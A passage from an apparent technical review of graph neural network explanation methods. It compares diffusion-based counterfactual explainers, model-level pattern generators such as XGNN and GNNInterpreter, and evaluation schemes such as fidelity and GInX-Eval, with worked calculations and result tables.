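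D4Explainer's competitors were weak on some datasets. On BA-3Motif, a random baseline scored 0.404 for accuracy, ahead of CF-GNNExplainer, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Most of the competitors were factual explainers that Chen and colleagues adapted by keeping only the edges ranked least important. Villia and colleagues point out that D4Explainer and several similar methods were tested mainly against competitors that can only delete edges. Chen and colleagues also left out CLEAR, which they name as the only earlier explainer that considers adding edges. The results are good evidence that adding edges helps, but they don't show that diffusion is the best way to choose which edges to add.

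### Measuring realism with MMD

To check whether the counterfactuals resemble real graphs, Chen and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that is high when x and y are similar:

MMD² = average k within set p + average k within set q − 2 × average k between p and q

If the average similarity is 0.9 within each set and 0.8 between them, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2. MMD² is 0 if graphs from different sets are as similar on average as graphs from the same set.

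The paper computes this distance for three properties: the number of neighbours each node has, the clustering coefficient (how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other), and the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. The table gives the sum of the three distances between the generated counterfactuals and the original test graphs, where lower is better.

| Dataset | D4Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer | Best other method |
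|---|---|---|---|
| BA-3Motif | 0.181 | 0.257 | 0.307 (SAExplainer) |
| Mutag | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.138 (SAExplainer) |
| BBBP | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.111 (Grad-CAM) |
| NCI1 | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.199 (GNNExplainer) |

D4Explainer has the lowest MMD on three of the four datasets and is narrowly second to SAExplainer, a gradient-based method, on Mutag. But an explainer that returned every test graph unchanged would have an MMD of 0, so a low MMD may partly reflect small edits. None of the three properties involves atom types, so swapping a carbon and a hydrogen in a molecule leaves the neighbour counts unchanged even though the result breaks the rules of chemistry.

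### Robustness and diversity

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues randomly added or removed edges with a probability of up to 10%, then explained both the original and the noisy graph. They measured how many of the most relevant edges in the first explanation reappeared in the second, with a modification ratio of 20% for every method. D4Explainer did best on BBBP, but performed comparably to PGExplainer on Mutag and to a gradient-based method on NCI1. The NCI1 result is hard to interpret beyond 5% noise, because only 65% of the noisy graphs kept their original label, so a good explanation might need to change too.

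The only evidence that D4Explainer finds diverse counterfactuals is a set of pictures. In them, D4Explainer changes a label either by breaking the original motif or by turning it into the motif of another class, whereas CF-GNNExplainer only breaks motifs. Chen and colleagues don't count how many different counterfactuals D4Explainer finds for one graph.

### Model-level explanations

In its model-level mode, D4Explainer generates a graph pattern for a whole class without an input graph. It uses the same denoising network but trains it with L_dist alone, since L_cf would push the output away from its class. The user chooses a class and a number of nodes, and the method then works as follows:

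1. Start from a random graph in which each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 1/2.
2. Run the denoising network and draw K candidate clean graphs from its edge probabilities.
3. Run f on every candidate and keep the one with the highest probability for the chosen class.
4. Add noise to that graph, slightly less than in the previous round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Sampling exactly in proportion to f's score would require scoring every possible clean graph. Six nodes form 15 pairs, which give 32,768 possible graphs, and eight nodes give about 268 million. Picking the best of K candidates takes much less computation, but it changes the distribution. As K grows, the result tends to have a more extreme score and to be less typical of the class. The output is therefore a high-scoring pattern rather than a fair sample from p(G | class).

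Chen and colleagues recommend at least 20 candidates and 50 rounds, which means running f at least 1,000 times. For six-node Mutag patterns with 20 candidates, the average class probability was 0.524 after 10 rounds, 0.812 after 50 and 0.832 after 100. On Tree-Cycle, the average reached 0.991 after only 10 rounds.

The D4Explainer paper compares its method with XGNN, which builds a pattern step by step with reinforcement learning. The reported figures are class probabilities averaged over 100 patterns.

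| Pattern | D4Explainer | XGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Mutag, 6 nodes | 0.832 | 0.523 |
| Mutag, 7 nodes | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| Mutag, 8 nodes | 0.920 | 0.875 |
| Tree-Cycle, 5 nodes | 0.991 | 0.968 |
| Tree-Cycle, 6 nodes | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Tree-Cycle, 7 nodes | 0.989 | 0.992 |

The large gap for six-node Mutag patterns shrinks to 3 points at seven nodes. D4Explainer's patterns are also sparser. If each edge counts once in each direction, the reported densities imply that its six-node Mutag patterns average 5 edges, just enough to connect six atoms, and that XGNN's average nearly 10, which would make a very crowded molecule.

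The advantage on Mutag may not be reliable. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2025) reports the reverse, with 0.433 for D4Explainer and 0.952 for XGNN, though it used a different type of base model and averaged over both classes. It also points out that D4Explainer doesn't generate node types. Without atom types, a nitro group looks the same as any other atom with two neighbours at the end of a pattern.

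Their own method, DiGNNExplainer, generates node types and features as well as edges. It trains a separate diffusion model for each graph size, generates 1,536 candidates without using f, and keeps the one with the highest score from f for each class. On MUTAG its patterns reached a class probability of 1.0, though this is less impressive because they were the best of so many candidates. They also contained 42.5% of the known motifs, compared with 29.4% for D4Explainer. On BA-3Motif, D4Explainer had the higher class probability (0.666 against 0.432), but its patterns contained fewer of the motifs. DiGNNExplainer is also slow on small datasets. It took almost two hours on MUTAG, compared with 11 minutes for D4Explainer.

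### Cost, fixed features and chemical validity

A trained D4Explainer takes 0.03 seconds to explain a Mutag molecule, which is about 90 times faster than CF-GNNExplainer and about as fast as PGExplainer. But its denoising network multiplies matrices with one row and one column per node, so the time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A graph with 3,000 nodes would take about a million times as long as a molecule with 30 atoms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method on large graphs.

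The counterfactual mode changes edges but not node features. It can move a nitro group but cannot replace its nitrogen with another element, which a chemist may find the more natural change. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension that adds Gaussian noise to the features, but leave it for future work. The adjacency matrix also records only whether two atoms share a bond, so it doesn't distinguish single from double bonds.

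D4Explainer does not enforce the rules of chemistry. The network may learn from the data that hydrogen forms one bond, but it can still generate a graph in which hydrogen forms two. A chemist would have to check each counterfactual before drawing conclusions from it.

### Later diffusion-based counterfactuals

Several later methods keep the diffusion model and change how it uses the target label. ICExplainer, from the paper *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, stays closest to D4Explainer. It estimates the distribution of the input graphs by variational inference, then uses this estimate to guide the denoising.

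*Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) introduced GDCE, which can also change atom and bond types. GDCE adds noise to the input for τ steps, enough to erase details but not the overall structure, and then removes the noise step by step while steering towards the target label. It steers using classifier-free guidance, in which a network predicts the clean graph with and without the label as input, and the difference between the two predictions is amplified. If a bond has a probability of 0.5 without the label and 0.6 with it, a guidance strength of 3 raises it to 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8.

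The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. In one test, GDCE had to remove one edge from eight-node planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges). With 50 steps of noise, 91% of the outputs were valid, all of the valid ones had the right number of edges, and they differed from the input by 1.57 edits on average, where 1 is ideal. With one step, only 14% were valid, and few of those had the right number of edges. With 200 steps, the average rose to 3.95 edits, almost as many as for a model that generated graphs without seeing the input.

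Drug-like molecules were much harder. The goal was to edit a molecule so that its logP, a measure of how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water, fell within a desirable range. With 10 steps of noise, 59% of the outputs were valid molecules and 32% of those hit the target, so about 19% succeeded overall. With 100 steps, only 8% succeeded overall. The targets in both tests were properties of the graphs themselves (an edge count and logP) rather than a graph neural network's predictions, so the tests measured how well GDCE edits graphs, which is only part of explaining a model.

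The successor, GDCE-I, does explain a classifier. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, train the diffusion model on f's predicted labels and try to keep edits small by reusing the same random noise. To sample an edge, the method adds a random number to the log-probability of each option and picks the highest total. Suppose a bond has a probability of 0.6 under the old label, and the random numbers are 0.5 for "bond" and 0.3 for "no bond". The totals are −0.01 and −0.62, so the bond stays. If the new label lowers the probability to 0.5, the same random numbers give totals of −0.19 and −0.39, and the bond still stays. At 0.4 the totals are −0.42 and −0.21, and the bond disappears. An edge changes only when the new label shifts its probability far enough. GDCE-I tries increasing amounts of noise and stops at the first graph that f assigns to the new class.

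In a test that used the same base model for every method on each dataset, GDCE-I changed f's label for 97% of molecules in Mutagenicity, 89% in Benzene, 85% of proteins in PROTEINS and nearly 100% of tweets in TWITTER. The best competing methods reached 92%, 67%, 81% and 53% respectively, while D4Explainer stayed below 30% on all four datasets. Bechtoldt and Bender rounded every edge to 0 or 1 before running f. They note that D4Explainer's original evaluation counted label changes on graphs with fractional edges, which makes its accuracy figures harder to trust.

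A method can have a high flip rate and still produce unrealistic graphs. GDCE-I's closest competitor on Mutagenicity was XPlore, from *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which uses gradients to change edges and node features without a diffusion model. Bechtoldt and Bender counted the outputs that were valid molecules and also changed the label given by a second, separately trained classifier. On Mutagenicity, 74% of GDCE-I's outputs met both conditions, compared with only 5% of XPlore's. On Benzene, GDCE-I's share fell to 36%, not far above D4Explainer's 29%. D4Explainer rarely changed a label on Benzene, but when it did, the output always met both conditions.

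The second classifier is meant to catch counterfactuals that exploit a quirk of f, which even graphs within the data distribution can do. But a user who wants to understand f itself also needs to know about its quirks.

GDCE-I's edits are also fairly large. On Mutagenicity, the edges it added and deleted totaled about a third of the original number, or ten in a molecule with 30 bonds, slightly more than the 30% maximum in Chen and colleagues' test. For molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring, GDCE-I changed f's label in 115 of 116 cases, and 93% of the counterfactuals altered the nitro group or the ring it was attached to, as a chemist would expect. In one case it replaced NO2 with SO2, an edit that D4Explainer cannot make.

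Reusing the noise contributed little to these results. When Bechtoldt and Bender drew fresh noise instead, the method changed f's label for every molecule, and the edits were no larger. The second classifier's label also changed for 88% of the outputs, compared with 89% for the full method. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the diffusion model and its guidance. The diffusion model has to be trained separately for each dataset, which methods such as CF-GNNExplainer avoid. Bechtoldt and Bender expect it to offer no advantage on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, where there is little realistic structure to learn.

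## XGNN and GNNInterpreter: generating a typical graph for each class

XGNN and GNNInterpreter, like D4Explainer's model-level mode, search for graphs that the base model f assigns to a chosen class with high probability, whether or not similar graphs occur in the data. A chemist could then study one small graph that f classifies as mutagenic instead of thousands of separate explanations.

Researchers had already generated typical images for each class by using gradient steps to adjust random pixels until the class score was as high as possible. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain in *XGNN* why this method doesn't carry over to graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so small adjustments are impossible. Allowing half-present edges would make the graph hard to read, whereas a blurry picture may still be recognisable. Gradient steps also can't enforce rules such as how many bonds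 an atom can form.

### XGNN: a reward for the class and a penalty for broken rules

XGNN uses reinforcement learning to build a graph one edge at a time. RC-Explainer does this too, but it selects edges from an input graph, while XGNN creates new ones. On MUTAG, a dataset whose molecules average 18 atoms, XGNN usually starts from a single carbon atom. At each step, a policy network picks an atom in the current graph and connects it to a second atom. The second atom can come from the graph or from a list of seven atom types. The user sets the maximum number of atoms and trains a new policy for each class.

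The reward for step t, which produces the graph G_{t+1}, has three parts:

R = [p(c | G_{t+1}) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ × average of [p(c | finished graph) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ × R_rules

Here c is the chosen class and ℓ is the number of classes, so a graph's reward is positive only if f gives c a probability above 1/ℓ. To compute the middle term, the policy completes the graph ten times from its current state. R_rules is negative if the step joins the same two atoms twice, exceeds the size limit or gives an atom too many bonds. XGNN undoes any step whose total reward is negative.

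Suppose a new atom brings the probability of "mutagenic" to 0.45, but the finished graphs average 0.80. With two classes, λ₁ = 1 and no rules broken, the reward is −0.05 + 0.30 = 0.25, so XGNN keeps the atom. The training loss printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would make well-rewarded steps less likely.

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a cycle. All the graphs generated for the cyclic class had cycles, and none of those for the acyclic class did. On MUTAG, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups. Many of the nonmutagenic ones contained chlorine, but XGNN could also start from a chlorine atom and generate a graph that f classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a flaw in f. It could equally mean that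 f had never learned chlorine as a rule, and that chlorine only appeared in several high-scoring graphs. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the generated graphs may not be real compounds, because XGNN's only chemical constraint is on the number of bonds per atom.

Other researchers had trouble getting XGNN to work. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful explanation on any of their tasks. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022) reports that XGNN never generated a graph larger than a single node for the "action" class of a film dataset.

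### GNNInterpreter: edge probabilities for one random graph

GNNInterpreter has no policy network. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, fix a maximum number of nodes and learn a probability for every possible edge, along with probabilities for the type of each node and edge. All of these are independent, so the probability of a graph is a product:

P(G) = Π P(x_i) × Π P(z_ij) P(a_ij)

The symbols x_i, z_ij and a_ij stand for the type of node i, the type of the edge between i and j, and whether that edge exists. GNNInterpreter adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent to solve

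maximise: average of φ_c(G) + μ × cos(ψ(G), ψ̄_c)

The first term, φ_c, is f's score for class c before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the second term, ψ(G) is the vector f computes for the whole graph G, and ψ̄_c is the average of these vectors over the training graphs in class c. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The second term replaces XGNN's hand-written rules. Wang and Shen reason that f has learned something about what real graphs look like, so a graph whose vector resembles the class average should be fairly realistic. When they generated mutagenic molecules without this term, f's score rose sharply but the nitro groups disappeared. They consider the higher-scoring graphs uninformative because they lie outside the data. But these graphs show that something other than a nitro group can produce a higher "mutagenic"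 score.

The term is a weak safeguard for two reasons. First, the cosine can't exceed 1, while the class score has no fixed limit, so a high class score can outweigh a low cosine. At μ = 10, the value used for MUTAG, an unrealistic graph with a class score of 30 and a cosine of 0.2 gets a total of 32, while a realistic one with a class score of 12 and a cosine of 0.95 gets 21.5. Second, f produces the vector and may give possible and impossible molecules similar vectors if the difference never mattered for its labels.

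GNNInterpreter uses relaxed Bernoulli sampling to get gradients, as PGExplainer does, with ten samples per update and a temperature of 0.2. Further penalties limit the expected number of edges and push the probabilities of edges that share a node closer together. The weight on the edge-count penalty ranges from 1 to 10,000 across the published settings, so users may need to try a wide range of values to find a good one.

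### Coupled in training, independent in sampling

Wang and Shen admit that real edges and features may depend on one another, but respond that gradients pass through f's message passing, which combines information from across the graph. The update to one edge's probability therefore depends on the current values of the others, and training adjusts the probabilities to fit one another.

This is true of training, but once training ends, the probabilities are fixed and GNNInterpreter samples each edge independently. Like PGExplainer, it therefore can't generate one pattern half the time and an alternative the other half, because some samples will mix parts of both.

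The objective doesn't reward variety. When each edge is either present or absent, the average objective changes linearly with each edge's probability if the others stay fixed, so it reaches its maximum when that probability is 0 or 1. Without the extra penalties, some single graph is therefore always at least as good as any mixture. To find several patterns for a class, Wang and Shen recommend rerunning the method from different random starting values.

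### Class probabilities and running times

Wang and Shen compared the two methods by the average probability f assigned to the target class over 1,000 generated graphs. They also tested random graphs.

| Dataset and class | Random graphs | XGNN | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.068 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG, nonmutagenic | 0.932 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Is_Acyclic, cyclic | 0.143 | 0.076 | 0.999 |
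| Is_Acyclic, acyclic | 0.857 | 0.927 | 1.000 |

GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 for XGNN, and 20 seconds on Is_Acyclic, compared with 45. Its probability on MUTAG was only slightly higher than XGNN's. On Is_Acyclic, XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes, which is too few for a cycle. Wang and Shen had to train their own base model for this test because they couldn't load the original one, so XGNN's failure doesn't directly contradict the results of Yuan and colleagues.

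A probability of 1.000 for "nonmutagenic" is unremarkable when random graphs average 0.932. This f seems to predict "nonmutagenic" unless the graph contains enough evidence of mutagenicity, and a generated graph can't display the absence of such evidence.

XGNN can't generate edge types, so it couldn't be used on Cyclicity, where the label depends on the colours of the edges in a cycle. It also gave no acceptable results on the other two synthetic datasets, Motif and Shape. GNNInterpreter's graphs had an average score of at least 0.918 for every class in the three datasets except the "lollipop" shape, which averaged 0.742. The "house" class in Motif averaged 0.918 with a standard deviation of 0.268, close to the largest possible for that average. About one graph in twelve must have scored near 0 while the rest scored near 1. Either chance in sampling the graphs or some failed training runs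 could have caused this.

### Does f use the pattern on real graphs?

A high class probability shows only that f assigns the generated graph to the class. Real graphs may not contain the pattern, and even if they do, f may not rely on it or may give the same answer without it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues require a model-level explanation to receive the right label and to appear commonly in the graphs that f places in the class, but neither XGNN nor GNNInterpreter checks the second requirement.

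Wang and Shen tested some of their patterns further. GNNInterpreter's graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups, so they attached between zero and five nitro groups to 1,000 small random graphs, filling the remaining places with other atoms. Adding nitro groups raised the average probability of "mutagenic" from 0.02 with none to 0.03, 0.08, 0.24, 0.60 and finally 0.93 with five. But f favours that label only once there are four nitro groups, which contain 12 atoms, and an average MUTAG molecule has only 18 atoms. In most real mutagens, f must also be using other features, unless the random graphs distorted its output.

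Their tests on Motif are better evidence that generated graphs can expose a model's mistakes. Graphs in the "House-X" class contain a house with both diagonals of the square drawn in. GNNInterpreter generated a different shape that f assigned to the class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen guessed from what the two shapes had in common that f relied on how many differently coloured neighbours certain nodes had. They built eight false motifs that satisfied this rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. Depending on the motif, f misclassified 55% to 88% of these graphs as "House-X", although it had classified 99.6% of ordinary test graphs correctly.

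A similar guess about the "Complete-4" class was less successful. Six of seven false motifs caused f to misclassify graphs about 60% of the time, but the seventh did so in only 2 of 5,000 graphs, so the guessed rule must leave something out. In both cases, the generated graph suggested the hypothesis, but the tests provided the evidence.

Research on image networks suggests that skipping those tests is risky. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose optimised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed natural images. They also found that unmanipulated networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones.

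### Later generators and the validity of their graphs

*GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows that a graph can score highly on both of GNNInterpreter's criteria, class probability and cosine similarity, without looking anything like a molecule from the dataset. It presents two such graphs for the nonmutagenic class, one with nearly every possible edge and one that is nearly a single chain. Both have a class probability of almost 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9.

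The similarity term can also pull the generated graph away from the correct motif, because it keeps the graph's vector near the class average. On Motif, Yue and colleagues found that f's accuracy fell from over 99% to almost zero when they removed the motifs, so f needs them. But the vectors for the motifs alone lay far from the vectors for whole graphs, probably because a motif has four or five nodes and a whole graph has more than 50.

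Yue and colleagues' method, GIN-Graph, trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, and adds a loss for the class probability. On the Motif dataset, GIN-Graph recovered all four motifs after they trimmed irrelevant nodes from the training graphs. GNNInterpreter missed three, even when they tried 1,000 sets of hyperparameters, but they couldn't obtain GNNInterpreter's original datasets.

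They also propose a score that combines probability, similarity and how close the number of edges per node is to the class average. This score rules out the chain and the overcrowded graph, but it would also penalise many correct motifs. Nonmutagenic molecules average 1.12 edges per node with a standard deviation of 0.044, so a lone six-carbon ring, which has exactly one edge per node, could score no more than 0.29 out of 1.

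*MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) avoids impossible molecular structures by assembling graphs from fragments of real molecules. It cuts the training molecules into motifs such as rings, learns which motifs matter for each class, and trains a variational autoencoder to join them. When motifs can be joined in several ways, it picks the way that gives the highest class probability. The table compares the share of generated graphs that are chemically valid with their average class probability.

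| Dataset | Valid, XGNN | Valid, GNNInterpreter | Valid, MAGE | Probability, XGNN | Probability, GNNInterpreter | Probability, MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.295 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.996 |
| PTC_MR | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| AIDS | 0.81 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.962 | 0.729 | 0.989 |

On Mutagenicity, five out of six of GNNInterpreter's graphs are impossible molecules, yet f gives nearly all of them a high class probability. MAGE's molecules are all valid because of the building blocks it uses, but this shows only that they could exist. A simpler version of MAGE that kept any motif with a high score from f alone reached a class probability of 0.989 on Mutagenicity, so class probability is weak evidence of whether MAGE's method of choosing motifs is better.

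Recovering known motifs is a stricter test. D4Explainer had the highest class probability on BA-3Motif, but Das and Heindorf found that it recovered only 21% of the motifs, compared with 30% for XGNN and 45% for GNNInterpreter.

*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) extends generation to counterfactuals that explain a whole model. It generates many altered graphs that change f's prediction, then selects a small set that represents the rest. This gives users contrasting examples, which a single high-scoring graph can't provide.

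### Rules that a single graph can't show

Azzolin and colleagues designed the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes to expose another limitation of generated graphs. Each graph may contain a house, a grid and a wheel, and belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of them. If a generator produces a graph with a house and a wheel, a user can't tell from it that a grid could replace either one, or that adding a grid would change the label.

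Their alternative, GLGExplainer, runs PGExplainer on every graph, groups similar explanatory subgraphs into concepts, and learns a logical formula over the concepts that matches f's predictions. The formulas gave the true label for 98% of test graphs on BAMultiShapes and 83% on Mutagenicity. This approach depends on the quality of PGExplainer's subgraphs. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reports that GLGExplainer sometimes gives conflicting rules on Mutagenicity, where one class's pattern is contained in the other's, and sometimes finds no rule on BBBP.

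LogicXGNN reports recovering the correct rule for class 1 from graphs with house, wheel and grid motifs. The rule is that a graph contains a house and a wheel, a house and a grid, or a wheel and a grid. Read literally, this includes graphs with all three motifs, which BAMultiShapes puts in class 0. The rule matches that dataset only if each pair also means that the third motif is absent.

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, object that a generated pattern can score highly without faithfully explaining a prediction. Their method, TreeX, keeps f's message-passing layers and final classifier but replaces the readout between them with a weighted sum of rules about which subgraphs are present. It chooses the weights to reproduce f's class scores as closely as possible. A user can then delete a rule from this reconstruction,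 which leaves f itself unchanged, and see how the reconstructed scores for a real graph change.

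## Scoring explanations on graphs the model has never seen

Fidelity scores are computed by running the base model f on part of a graph, either the explanatory subgraph alone (the keep score) or the rest of the graph without it (the remove score). But f was trained on complete graphs, so its output on a fragment may be unreliable, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. If the prediction changes when f receives only a nitro group, the group may be unimportant to the original prediction, or the training data may not have included any molecules with only two bonds.

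Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, compared the correct explanation of one Mutag molecule, according to the answer key, with an adversarial subgraph ten edits away from it. The probability of the molecule's label fell by 0.627 when f received only the correct explanation, but rose by 0.030 when f received only the adversarial subgraph. The remove score also favoured the adversarial subgraph, by 0.697 to 0.619.

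Amara and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they ranked explainers by fidelity. They included three artificial explainers as controls. Truth gives high scores to the edges in the answer key, Inverse gives high scores to all other edges, and Random gives every edge a random score. On BA-2Motifs, Random had the highest fidelity. On MNISTbin, which turns images of handwritten zeros and ones into graphs of image patches, Inverse had by far the highest. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with an answer key except Benzene.

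The number of edges kept may explain part of this result. Amara and colleagues ran f on the complete masks of the three controls, but on only the top ten edges of each real explainer. On MNISTbin, Inverse keeps about three quarters of the edges and Truth keeps the remaining quarter, so Inverse gives f a graph much closer to the original. The result still counts against fidelity as a measure, since an explanation scores better when it leaves the graph nearly intact, but it is weaker evidence that unfamiliar graphs are the cause.

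### GInX-Eval: remove, fine-tune, test

Amara and colleagues' alternative, GInX-Eval, lets the model get used to graphs with missing edges before testing it on them. It works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges of each graph by score.
2. Delete the top fraction t of edges from every training and test graph.
3. Fine-tune f on the reduced training graphs, which means continuing its training from its current weights.
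4. Measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat for larger values of t, in steps of 0.1.

The GInX score is the resulting error rate:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction t

A high score means that the explainer picked edges the model could not do without, even after it had a chance to adapt. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put those edges first:

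EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on complete graphs, 0.70 after removing the top 10% of edges, and 0.60 after removing 20% or more. GInX rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.40, so EdgeRank is 1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29. If another explainer ranks the important edges near the bottom, accuracy might stay at 0.90 until 80% of the edges are gone and then drop to 0.60. GInX(0.9) is again 0.40, but EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

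Amara and colleagues delete edges because setting their weights to zero doesn't remove them completely. Their GIN adds a transformed copy of the edge weight to the neighbour's vector, so an edge with weight zero still carries a message. Accuracy fell only about a tenth as much with zeroed weights as with deleted edges.

The procedure is slow. One fine-tuning run of the GIN took 67 seconds on Mutag, so testing ten removal levels with five random seeds each takes about 56 minutes per explainer. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other metrics and answer keys, not for routine use.

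### Truth, Inverse and Random

The three controls test GInX-Eval itself. Accuracy should fall quickly when the edges that Truth ranks highest are removed, but not when those that Inverse ranks highest are. Amara and colleagues tested this on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset they built so that neither class's motif contains the other's. Motifs make up only 6.5% of its edges, so the top 90% of Inverse's ranking can be removed without removing any motif edges.

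Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three controls. It fell even with Inverse, which left everything needed to classify the graphs. With fine-tuning, Inverse did not reduce accuracy, while accuracy dropped sharply after Truth removed 10% of the edges and after Random removed 20%. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning separates the effect of unfamiliar graphs from the effect of losing important edges.

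But Random did about as much damage as Truth on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues explain that random removal removes a few motif edges, which may be enough to ruin the motif. On BA-2Motifs, if each edge is removed with probability 0.3, all six edges of a house remain only 12% of the time. An explainer that beats Random by a small margin may therefore be excellent, and even one that only matches Random may have found the motif.

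GInX-Eval also can't distinguish explainers when the model can classify the graphs without the edges. On MNISTbin, removing most of the edges changed accuracy by only about a percentage point, probably because the position and brightness of each patch are enough to tell a zero from a one. On Mutag, the fine-tuned model was still 85% accurate with a random half of the bonds removed, compared with about 91% on complete molecules.

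### Conflicting conclusions about generative explainers

Amara and colleagues tested five explainers that they class as generative: GSAT, D4Explainer, PGExplainer, RCExplainer (judging by the citation, Bajaj and colleagues' counterfactual method) and GraphCFE (another name for CLEAR). For each dataset, they compared explainers mainly at one removal level, close to the share of edges in the answer key: 0.1 for Mutag and BA-HouseGrid, 0.2 for Benzene, and 0.3 for the others.

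Their conclusions about these methods do not agree with one another:

| Part of the paper | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Comparison with Random | PGExplainer and RCExplainer are no better than Random, and neither are Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion |
| GInX at the chosen levels | GSAT and D4Explainer are competitive with Random and Truth, but so are GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, so generative methods are not necessarily better |
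| EdgeRank | PGExplainer and RCExplainer have good GInX scores but usually order edges poorly, while D4Explainer, GraphCFE, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer do well on both scores |
| Appendix | Only generative methods can beat a random guess, on all datasets and networks |

The figures support the conclusion that generative methods are not necessarily better. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fit each graph separately, are in the leading group with GSAT and D4Explainer, and the same group leads in the plots for zeroed edge weights. This contradicts the appendix. The two verdicts on PGExplainer and RCExplainer are easier to reconcile, because a method can score well and still not beat Random when Random scores nearly as well as Truth.

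The clearest finding is that gradient-based methods and Occlusion had the lowest GInX scores on every dataset except Benzene, although they had often ranked above GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on Fidelity. The paper plots the scores of individual methods without listing the numbers, so the gaps are hard to measure.

### A different model after fine-tuning

The main objection to GInX-Eval is that a fine-tuned model is no longer the model being explained. Suppose f classifies molecules by their nitro groups, but in this dataset a certain ring predicts the label equally well. An explainer correctly highlights the nitro groups, and GInX-Eval deletes them. During fine-tuning, the model learns to use the ring, and accuracy stays at 0.90. The GInX score is only 0.10, which makes the nitro groups look unimportant, although f relied only on them.

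GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining graph contains. This is useful for checking an answer key, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to f. GInX-Eval also requires permission to retrain the model. Amara and colleagues suggest using it on models that are available only through an online interface, but that interface would have to allow fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because outsiders often cannot change the model they want to explain.

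Redundant edges cause a related problem even when the model doesn't change its strategy. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one leaves accuracy unchanged. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay flat while the explainer removes correlated edges, then drop suddenly once the last one is gone. At a fixed removal level, an explainer that finds one complete nitro group may score no better than one that finds neither.

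### ProxyExplainer: a familiar graph around the subgraph

Another option is to leave f unchanged and give it a more familiar input. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this while training an explainer. PGExplainer's training loss has the same weakness as the keep score, because it depends on f's output for a masked graph. The paper's method, ProxyExplainer, builds a full graph around each candidate explanation and runs f on that instead.

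The explainer is much like PGExplainer with GSAT's KL penalty added. One autoencoder reconstructs the explanatory subgraph, and a second, variational autoencoder produces a randomly altered version of the rest of the graph. ProxyExplainer adds the two outputs to form the proxy graph, runs f on it, and updates the explainer according to how well f recovers the label. It alternates between training the explainer and training the autoencoders, which learn to make proxy graphs resemble the originals.

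The comparison below shows explanation AUC for a GCN, averaged over ten runs. MixupExplainer is an earlier method that attaches the explanation to the non-explanatory part of a different graph.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 0.832 ± 0.032 | 0.863 ± 0.103 | 0.977 ± 0.009 |
| Benzene | 0.793 ± 0.054 | 0.611 ± 0.032 | 0.845 ± 0.036 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 ± 0.036 | 0.811 ± 0.006 | 0.934 ± 0.005 |
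| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 ± 0.018 | 0.706 ± 0.013 | 0.758 ± 0.068 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.734 ± 0.117 | 0.906 ± 0.059 | 0.935 ± 0.008 |
| BA-3Motifs | 0.796 ± 0.010 | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.960 ± 0.008 |

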